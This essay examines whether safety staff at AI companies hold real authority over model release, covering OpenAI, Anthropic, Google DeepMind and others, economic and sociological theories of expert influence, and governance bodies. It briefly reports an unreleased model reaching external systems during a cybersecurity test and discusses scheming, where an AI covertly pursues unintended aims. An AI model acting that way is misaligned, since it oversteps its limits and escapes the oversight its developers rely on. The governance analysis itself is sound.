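# Do safety researchers at AI companies hold real decision authority?

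## What decision authority means in an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI systems, called models, and sell access to them. They also employ safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. Executives usually decide whether to release a model to the public, to selected customers or inside the company. Safety staff may have two kinds of power over that decision. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to block it. Influence is the ability to change a decision that someone else has the right to make. A person can have one without the other. For example, an adviser who has no vote may get a launch delayed by sending one message, and an officer who does have a vote may never have used it to oppose the chief executive.

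### How a model reaches release

A frontier model is one of the most capable current AI models. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts text, code and images well. The model then goes through rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that scores highly.

Companies typically test their models for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and again afterwards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published policies of twelve companies, lists the three most common worries: that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone mount a cyberattack, or automate AI research. Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, because a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better tools. The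 company then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards.

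Safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, running separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and protecting the weights from theft. Safeguards can also limit who gets access, so a company often has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with fewer restrictions.

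Specialists then write a recommendation that sets out what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews this material and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership then decides. Other companies follow different schedules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), experts draft a general risk report every three to six months, and the company adds a separate analysis when it releases a markedly more capable model.

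In practice the steps overlap, and employees may have used a model for weeks before the public gets it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own precautions. Some of the decisions that matter most for safety therefore come well before launch. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. A researcher who could veto only public release would have no formal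 say in either matter.

### Who counts as safety staff

Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and how to notice when it does not. Much of this research is long-term and not tied to a launch, though some of it directly affects how the company trains its next model. Evaluators build and run the tests for whether a model is dangerous. The company compares their results with its thresholds, so they are the safety staff most likely to have bad news in the week of a launch.

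Red teams try to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. Companies often hire outsiders for this. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. These contractors are not safety staff in the sense used here. They risk losing a contract rather than a career, and they rarely sit in the meeting where executives decide. Policy staff write the rules on acceptable use, help draft the thresholds and deal with governments.

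Alignment researchers and evaluators have different conflicts of interest. An alignment researcher who trained the model to refuse dangerous requests has helped make the product, so she would be assessing her own work if she also judged whether it was safe to sell. An evaluator has more distance from the product. OpenAI described a similar division in 2023, when it announced a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks alongside an existing Safety Systems team that built solutions.

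The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the team's work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts both versions and notes that the division by subject is not disputed. For decision authority, whether the team was formally disbanded matters less than whether anyone still sees all the results together and can object based on them. Constantin first wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, Saachi Jain, which would give her the whole picture.

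### Degrees of power

Consider a hypothetical AI company that plans to launch a model on a Thursday. On Tuesday, a late test shows that the model, given improved tools, broke into 9 of 20 practice networks, up from 2 in an earlier test. The company's threshold for extra safeguards is 5, and building those safeguards would take three weeks. Ruth, the head of safety, thinks the launch should wait. What happens next depends on which of six rights she holds.

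The weakest form of authority is the right to be informed. Ruth receives the test result, and on Wednesday she receives an email with the chief executive's decision to launch. Nobody had to consult her before the decision, and she can write back only in the way that anyone else in the company can.

If a safety researcher has a right to be consulted, the chief executive must hear her before deciding whether to launch. He can still go ahead if she asks for a three-week delay. A late-night phone call would satisfy the rule, and nobody would have to record it.

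The right to recommend affects the written record more than the decision. A safety researcher puts her advice in writing, and the chief executive has to accept or reject it. He can still launch against her advice, but both her advice and his refusal are then on record, where a board member or a court may one day read them. That makes the advice harder to ignore. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has roughly this power, since the company's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations.

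Signing off goes further, because Ruth must sign a statement such as "testing is complete and the results are within our thresholds" before the launch can proceed. The model broke into 9 networks, so she cannot honestly sign, and the launch stalls. But a sign-off covers only what is in the statement. Had the model broken into 4 networks, she would have had to sign, however uneasy she felt about the jump from 2. The chief executive might also shorten the statement to "testing is complete", or ask her deputy to sign instead.

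A veto lets Ruth stop the launch on her own judgement, whether 9 networks are broken or 4. If others can override her, the strength of the veto depends on who they are and how hard it is for them to do so. If the chief executive can reverse her with a phone call, she has little more than a right to recommend. If reversing her takes a written decision, with reasons, from a majority of the board, and the board cannot meet before Monday, Thursday's launch is off whatever the board thinks of her argument. Even a veto that is later overridden can delay a launch by several days, which leaves time for another test.

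If Ruth has a veto that nobody can override, the company cannot launch the model until she is satisfied. The arguments against giving anyone this power are serious. The jump from 2 to 9 might come from a badly configured practice network, and if Ruth refuses to believe that, no one can overrule her. Meanwhile, a less careful competitor may take the company's customers. The argument for the veto is that some harms are irreversible. A launch three weeks late does limited damage, but a company cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. Even this veto offers limited protection if the chief executive can dismiss Ruth, because her successor can lift it.

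The order describes formal rights, and a person's actual influence may not match it. If Ruth has only a right to be consulted but her last three warnings all proved correct, she may get her three weeks. She may also hold a veto and keep quiet because she expects to need the chief executive's goodwill next month. Companies don't always make clear which right they have granted. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for setting out how the company decides to proceed or stop, but the researchers found it was still unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They scored documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents.

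### Terms from management and engineering

A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct an employee, assess her work and can remove her. It matters for safety because an evaluator's manager may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. If she finds a problem that could delay the launch, she has to raise it with the person who appraises her work. Some organisations add a second line that bypasses this manager, for example from a chief risk officer directly to the board.

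A dual ladder is a pair of promotion tracks, one for managers and one for technical experts, with nominally equal rank and pay. Engineering firms use it so that good specialists can be promoted without becoming managers. Equal rank does not by itself give specialists an equal say in decisions.

Process safety means preventing explosions, toxic releases and other major accidents at industrial plants. Engineers treat it separately from preventing everyday injuries because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A refinery can go years without a worker breaking an arm while a pipe corrodes towards rupture. AI companies face a similar problem. Users report wrong or offensive answers every day, but a model's ability to help with a weapon may go unnoticed unless someone tests for it.

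A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on testing for severe risks and on who decides what follows. In the first, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and to appoint an officer to carry out the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements* contain conditions for halting a release. Companies adopted frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework alongside its first to explain how its practices fit laws like this (OpenAI 2026).

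The three lines model, common in banks and other large companies, divides responsibility for risk. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, checks both and answers to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the model's main custodian, issued a revised text in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure. Safety staff at AI companies don't fit neatly into the model. Those who build safeguards seem to belong to the first line and those who judge the results to the second, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's safety officer belongs to.

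Second-line status would in any case be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The IIA's earlier paper described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", since their advice forms part of management's own decisions. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies adopt the model, but also lists objections to it. Second-line staff can come to share the outlook of the profit-seekers they work beside, may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, three quarters said their organisation followed the model, yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk.

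### Five questions to put to any arrangement

1. Who decides? The answer should be a person or a post, since "leadership" can mean one executive or ten. It may also differ between public release, internal use and the continuation of a training run.

2. Who can stop it? A right to stop a launch is worth little if the Tuesday result reaches its holder on Friday, or if she may use it only on grounds that the result does not meet.

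3. Who can overrule the stop? The number of people needed, the time it takes them and whether they must give written reasons all bear on how often they will do it.

4. Who can remove the objector? Dismissal is the plainest way, but a new manager or a reorganisation can do the same work. Anthropic's policy promises to protect staff who report breaches of it from retaliation. Such a promise helps someone who reports a broken rule, and does less for someone who objects to a launch that the rules allow.

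5. Who outside learns of it? Regulators, customers and the press can respond only to what reaches them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, would assess its models and safeguards from within the company, under agreed rules on disputes and publication. If Ruth's company launches on Thursday over her objection, would assessors like these find out that she had objected, and would they be free to publish it?

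## Theories of when expert knowledge shapes a decision

A chief executive with full formal authority over a launch may still do whatever his head of safety recommends, because only she has studied the test results. Economists have modelled when this happens, while sociologists have mostly studied why it often doesn't.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from "real authority", its term for effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss employs an expert to investigate several projects that at first look identical to both of them. Each project would bring the boss some profit and the expert some private benefit, such as experience or a better reputation. At least one is bad enough that neither person would pick a project without knowing more.

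The two then investigate separately. The boss learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The expert learns everything with probability e. She proposes a project, and the boss can accept it, choose another or do nothing.

A boss who knows the facts chooses the option he prefers, whatever the expert proposes. If he doesn't know them but the expert does, he accepts her proposal because on average it serves him better than doing nothing. The expert therefore has real authority in the second case, which happens with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the boss knows the facts and e is the probability that the expert does.

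Suppose the expert learns the facts nine times in ten (e = 0.9). If her boss is overloaded and rarely looks into things himself (E = 0.2), her proposal prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If he knows the subject well (E = 0.8), the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Her knowledge and the formal rights are the same in both cases, but she has four times as much real authority under the overloaded boss.

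The gap could be wider in practice, because e depends on how hard the expert works. Her effort benefits her only when the boss doesn't overrule her, so in the model her reward for investigating is proportional to 1−E. If having a well-informed boss discouraged her enough to lower e to 0.5, her proposals would prevail only 10% of the time. Aghion and Tirole use this effect to explain why a boss might give up formal authority. An expert who can't be overruled has more reason to investigate, but the boss loses control wherever their preferences differ.

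All of this assumes that the boss and the expert want partly the same things. Where their goals diverge, the expert may withhold information. Giving the boss a briefing that makes his own investigation easier helps her if he would probably choose something she likes anyway, but hurts her if he would use what he learns to overrule her. Similarly, an evaluator who expects her manager to argue away every finding has a reason to send him the conclusion without the data.

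### When release is the default

In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead until the boss approves it. A head of safety who opposes a launch is usually in a worse position, because the product team has already proposed it, customers may be expecting the model soon, and the launch goes ahead unless she objects convincingly. The table applies the same probabilities to both defaults.

| Who knows the facts | Chance if E = 0.2 | Chance if E = 0.8 | Default: do nothing | Default: release |
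|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss | 0.20 | 0.80 | He follows his own judgement | He follows his own judgement |
| Only the expert | 0.72 | 0.18 | Her proposal goes ahead | The launch goes ahead unless she convinces him |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.02 | Nothing happens | The launch goes ahead |

Under the release default, the formula needs another term for the chance that an uninformed boss finds the objection convincing. If that chance is 30% (an invented figure), the expert's 0.72 under the busy boss falls to about 0.22 for a launch she has good reason to oppose. His ignorance was the source of her power, but now gives her much less of it. She may even want him to know more, since an informed boss is better able to recognise a sound objection.

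How convincing an expert can be depends partly on her evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the boss can check it once someone shows it to him, and soft if he has to take the expert's word. In the example of Ruth, the head of safety at a company about to launch a model, a result of 9 networks broken against a threshold of 5 is hard information. Her unease about a jump from 2 to 4, which is still below the threshold, is soft, and a chief executive who thinks safety staff are generally too cautious will discount it.

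Urgency can also help either side. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time a decision allows, the less the boss investigates before accepting the proposal in front of him. This strengthens an expert who is making the proposal, but before a launch it strengthens the product team, because the launch is their proposal.

A boss can restore the cautious default by refusing to approve anything until someone shows him that it is safe. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one project would do real harm and the information is hard, meaning that the boss can verify it. An uninformed boss then accepts the expert's proposal only after she shows him evidence that it is not the harmful project. If a company applied this rule to a launch, the product team would have to convince the boss that the launch was safe. The rule would not help much with dangers that nobody can test for well.

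### Hopkins on warnings that never arrive

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the expert speaks directly to the person who decides. In a large company, there may be several managers between them. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, thinks safety warnings often get no further than the first manager.

Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, set out the hypothesis that decentralised safety structures make major accidents more likely. In a decentralised company, each site manager is responsible for the site's schedule, costs, production and safety, and the site's safety engineers report to that manager. When an engineer recommends an expensive precaution, the manager immediately weighs it against output, and no senior engineer at head office hears the argument. Warnings can fail to reach head office without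 anyone suppressing them. For example, if each warning must pass through three managers and each manager passes on 80% of the warnings he hears (invented figures), only about half reach the top.

The researchers observed an oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017. Each site's safety manager answered to the head of the site and had only a "dotted line" to the safety experts at head office, meaning the manager could consult them but did not work for them. When the company reorganised its human resources staff, however, it made them answer to head office.

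At two of the company's production facilities, a backup pump in a safety system went out of service. Staff at one facility treated this as a change in risk, analysed it and paid for a temporary replacement supply. Staff at the other filled in the forms, concluded that nothing had changed and carried on for almost two months without extra precautions, until the regulator discovered this on an inspection and stopped operations there. If one group of experts opposed a plan, staff at the company's sites also asked another group.

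The case is better evidence of how warnings get lost than of how often they get lost. Monteiro and her co-authors chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, so they had no centralised company to compare it with. The first facility also handled its pump well under the same structure.

Hopkins described his remedy in *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, an interview with the safety specialist Trish Kerin (2024). He said companies should put their "voices for safety" into a separate function, headed by a chief engineer or chief risk officer who answers directly to the chief executive. These specialists would still work inside the business units, but senior people in their own function would assess them. They would not receive bonuses based on production, profit or cost reduction. BP adopted this design after the Deepwater Horizon disaster,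 and Hopkins credits it with a significant improvement in process safety.

Centralising also delays decisions, because they pile up at the top, and the specialists can run out of time. At the oil and gas company, a single expert did the corporate safety division's technical process safety work, which Monteiro and colleagues call "an impossible workload".

Letting experts take warnings directly to the chief executive works best when the pressure to dismiss those warnings comes from middle managers. At an AI company, the chief executive may be the person who most wants the launch, and so would still have reason to discount a warning. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, created a safety function that reports to the board of directors instead.

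### Decoupling

A company can also add the new reporting line to its organisation chart and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations build elaborate formal structures even though, as researchers kept finding, people's daily work departs from them. They argued that laws, professions and public opinion treat certain departments, job titles and procedures as signs of a properly run organisation, so having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work.

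Following the official structure strictly often gets in the way of production, so managers keep the structure but let people work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It lasts because managers avoid inspecting too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Their examples include the safety programmes that organisations adopt as safety becomes a public issue with its own laws and professionals. A decoupled safety committee at an AI company might meet before every launch and write careful recommendations without changing the models or their launch dates.

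*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had set up standard review processes and tools, but they had little authority over products and made progress mainly when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. They found it hard to get attention for speculative harms. Most interviewees were not testing for catastrophic risks, and people can misjudge their own influence. But the difficulty with speculative harms is probably greater for frontier safety staff, who spend much of their time on disasters that have not yet happened.

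Hopkins thinks structure shapes behaviour, while Meyer and Rowan think it often fails to. Two examples from Hopkins's 2018 talk, *The use and abuse of culture*, suggest when each view is right. Railway managers in Australia wanted trains to run on time, so staff compiled punctuality figures for top management twice a day and supervisors questioned late drivers, whom the railway could fine or suspend. Drivers took punctuality so seriously that an inquiry into a crash at Glenbrook, in New South Wales, named their concern with it as one of the causes. BP, by contrast, taught workers at its Texas City refinery to report warning signs but gave nobody extra resources to respond, and the workers soon became disillusioned. The railway's managers measured what they wanted and acted on the figures. A reporting line for safety staff is unlikely to change much unless somebody also tracks their warnings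 and acts on them.

### Would a veto change who gets the job?

A veto lets its holder stop a launch no matter how many managers have ignored her, so it seems to solve both problems. But it also gives the chief executive a stronger reason to care who holds the post. If he would accept an independent-minded adviser but would give a veto only to someone agreeable, the company has to choose between an independent adviser without a veto and an agreeable one with it.

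In an invented example, a company faces 100 launches it ought to stop. A sharp adviser without a veto recognises the danger in 80 of them and persuades the chief executive to stop 40. A milder officer with a veto recognises the danger in 50 and is willing to block 30, so the company is safer with the adviser.

This result depends on how often the adviser persuades the chief executive. If she succeeds in fewer than 37.5% of the cases she spots, the officer stops more launches. She might persuade him only one time in five on the launches he wants most, which would reduce her total to 16 in 100. The officer might also give in more often on those launches, particularly if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. A full comparison would also include false alarms, which this example leaves out, by counting the safe launches that each of them would delay.

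There is some evidence for this kind of selection in government. Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. He found that the more independence from ministers a regulator had by law, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. According to scilog's *between party politics and independence*, the share of new leaders with such ties rose from 14% at the least independent regulators to 35% at the most independent. His explanation is that politicians who can't give an agency orders try to put an ally in charge of it.

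The comparison with companies is loose. Party membership is a crude measure of compliance, and even at the most independent regulators, about two thirds of senior officials had no tie to a governing party. Governments may also appoint party members to independent agencies simply because the jobs are attractive rewards. Still, the study provides some evidence for the objection.

One reply is that a chief executive who wants a quiet head of safety can hire one whether or not the post carries a veto. Aghion and Tirole note that bosses can bring their subordinates' goals closer to their own through recruitment and training. The objection therefore depends on how much a veto strengthens the temptation to hire such a person.

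A veto may also make its holder investigate harder. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an expert with the last word does so because her findings are more likely to be used. If the milder officer then recognised 70 of the 100 dangerous launches and still blocked 60% of those she recognised, she would stop 42, slightly more than the adviser. A company could also keep the sharp adviser, require her to put her advice in writing, and give the veto to someone else who must read it.

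The most direct reply is to have the board, not the chief executive, appoint the head of safety, and to let only the board remove her. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that dividing appointment power among several bodies may make it harder for a government to install loyalists. His evidence on dismissal is more encouraging, since he found that formal independence protected agency heads with ties to opposition parties from early removal. A head of safety with similar protection could object without first considering whether she would lose her job.

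But a board that relies on the chief executive for information may appoint whomever the chief executive suggests. In his interview with Kerin, Hopkins said that most board members lack the technical competence to judge whether a company is complying with its own safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They depend on senior executives, who depend on subordinates under heavy pressure to report that all is well. Board appointment would therefore help most where some directors can question a candidate on the technical work and have their own sources inside the company. Banks offer a closer parallel than regulators, since researchers have measured how the standing of risk officers relates to the risks banks take.

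### Asking the decision-maker to show understanding

Another approach leaves the chief executive's formal authority unchanged but tries to make him better informed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the person who decides on deployment should state in writing what he understands of the safety argument (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). They worry that deadlines leave too little time for scrutiny, and that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that no human properly understands.

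In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims that he understands enough to make a particular decision, and supports the claim on four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- why he is facing this decision rather than some alternative

For each subject, he should be able to reason through the material, explain it in his own words, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. Suggested tests include defending the safety case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument.

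A chief executive who can't reconstruct part of the argument himself may rely on people who can, provided he says so and explains why he trusts them. He also lists what he doesn't understand and marks whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, he must learn what he is missing, justify relying on someone else, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the statement would record where the executive is using his own knowledge and where an expert has real authority.

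Barrett and his co-authors tried the method over 12 weeks, with a team of four playing safety experts and decision-makers. In their scenario, the chief executive of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people, wanted to use an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The team looked mainly at the risk of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for using its models inside Google, and found that it depended on Google's oversight, which a customer would not have.

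As the team worked through the argument, they narrowed the planned use from the whole company to its product developers and added controls to the design. Eventually they replaced the decision to deploy with a decision on whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the safety argument themselves.

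This is modest evidence that the exercise can change a decision. Everyone involved was there to try out the method, and no real chief executive had a launch date to meet. The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. A hurried executive might have his staff draft the statement and then sign it, which would be decoupling again. In a larger company, a chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not yet know how the chief executive could show that his trust in that whole chain is justified.

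## What AI companies' rules and reporting lines give safety staff

Under AI companies' safety frameworks, safety staff have a large role in assessing a model but little say in what happens to it. At OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, specialists assess the model and executives decide whether to release it. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the first two people to hold that post were co-founders with other senior jobs, not full-time safety staff.

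### Six companies' rules

In the table, "not in framework" means that the company's published framework gives no answer.

| Company and date of text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Who can override | Head of safety's manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The decider, or a committee of the board | The board can reverse the decider | Not in framework |
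| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, read literally; in one case also the board or the Trust | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal council | The council | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | The leadership team | Not in framework | Not in framework |
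| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The same executives | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| xAI, 2025 | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework |

Google DeepMind comes closest to making caution the default. Once a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, so the product team has to persuade that body. But Google gives only examples of which bodies might decide. One is its AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led in 2025. Another is its Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King chaired that year. Outsiders can't tell which council would rule on a given model, or how many of its members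 would be safety staff.

At Microsoft, staff submit a written case that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the responsible executives approve or reject it. Meta's leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers but did not state who decides on a release.

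OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks both let the decision-maker delegate the decision, which is normal in a large company. But neither framework prevents the decision-maker from delegating it to the executive who most wants the launch.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior safety staff from several teams. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and pick its chair, so a member who often opposes launches must rely on those same leaders to reappoint her.

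The group has more authority to make findings about a model than to decide what the company does in response. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests and send the group a report on what the model can do. The group then determines whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision.

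The group's findings determine when a model must have safeguards. Before deployment, a model at the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level must have them during development too. For example, if a product team regards a new version as a minor update but it turns out to be unexpectedly good at biology, the group can bring it under the framework and place it at "High", and the product team then has to produce safeguards.

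Next, the group judges whether those safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend changes, and it commits to keeping its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept a risk that the group would not. Under the framework, no model at "High" may be released with inadequate safeguards, but someone outside the group ultimately decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

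Overruling the group would at least leave a record. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. In the earlier example, colleagues of Ruth, the head of safety, could find out that she had objected.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit when OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but they don't give anyone else a say in the decision. At Anthropic, the board can become involved when an argument is based on competitors' behaviour.

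It is harder to judge how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. In the 2025 text, the company expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical". In August 2026 it was preparing another version, eWeek reported. When OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical" on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI did announce stronger safeguards for Astra, but the framework applied to its most dangerous model was one the company had expected to replace by then.

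A different document, OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, has legal force in California. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy new laws, and it serves as the company's official framework under state law. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable, "as informed by" the group's recommendations. For detail on who decides, it refers readers to an appendix of the older framework. It is uncertain whether ignoring that appendix would break the law.

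### The OpenAI committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September, the company made it an independent oversight body with authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. At that stage, this authority came from a board decision, which a later board could have reversed.

The authority of OpenAI's safety committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on conditions. One condition gives the committee power to require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the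 release.

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under the agreement, its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, could attend the company's board meetings but not be a member of that board. When the restructuring took effect, every other Foundation director was also a director of the company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who was not on the company's board. The Foundation's full board could presumably replace the committee's members if it disliked their decisions, but abolishing the committee's power would breach OpenAI's commitments to two states.

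The committee is more a possible ally for safety staff than a source of authority. It can review leadership's decisions and require reports from them, so much of its information comes from the people it oversees. Hopkins saw the same weakness in corporate boards. Kolter's technical background should help, since he can read an evaluation himself. But in November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Even an unused veto can make executives more careful, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee's veto has that effect.

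OpenAI gives the committee a weaker role in revising the company's rules. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department manages revisions, and the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" but does not need its approval to make them.

### What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". Read literally, this lets her veto such decisions, so she could object to a training run as well as a launch.

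The officer has several other duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- checking that major contracts are consistent with it
- making sure that the work it requires has enough staff and money
- dealing with reports that someone has broken it
- deciding what its wording means

The last of these could matter as much as the approval, because the policy covers "relevant" decisions and the officer has a lot of influence over which decisions count as relevant.

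Gaps in the policy make the officer's veto less secure. She and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It describes the officer as a designated member of staff but does not specify who designates her, how long she serves, or who can remove her.

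In practice, the post has gone to people who would be hard to push aside. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, held it first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive with less fear for his career than an employee could. But he also has a large personal stake in the company, and a chief science officer helps create the models whose risks he is judging. That may be why Stelling and colleagues could not place the post in either the first line or the second. The post gives a strong formal right to someone close to the safety staff, but the staff must still persuade him.

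The Risk Report is the main occasion for using that right. In-house experts assess the danger and draft the report, other employees criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer decide on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body described below. A researcher who thinks the analysis is wrong can therefore reach the directors without relying on her manager to pass her criticism on. The problem of lost warnings that Hopkins describes should be smaller here than in most companies, at least for written criticism.

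However, Anthropic releases new models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it releases a markedly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, which the procedure for drafting, criticism and joint approval does not cover. The only consent the policy requires for such a release is the officer's, under the officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions.

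### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and changed what the chief executive and the officer approve. The officer's right to approve is almost unchanged from the 2025 version, in which the two already made the final decision together.

Until then, the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic's 2025 text allowed a model to stay under the ordinary standard only if it was far enough from the next threshold. Otherwise, it called for the stronger safeguards, with prompt interim measures if those were not ready. An officer who opposed a launch could point to a missing safeguard that was required by a rule the company had already accepted.

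Under the new policy, the report explains why the benefits justify the risks. Most of the stricter standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a model that can greatly speed up AI research and a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

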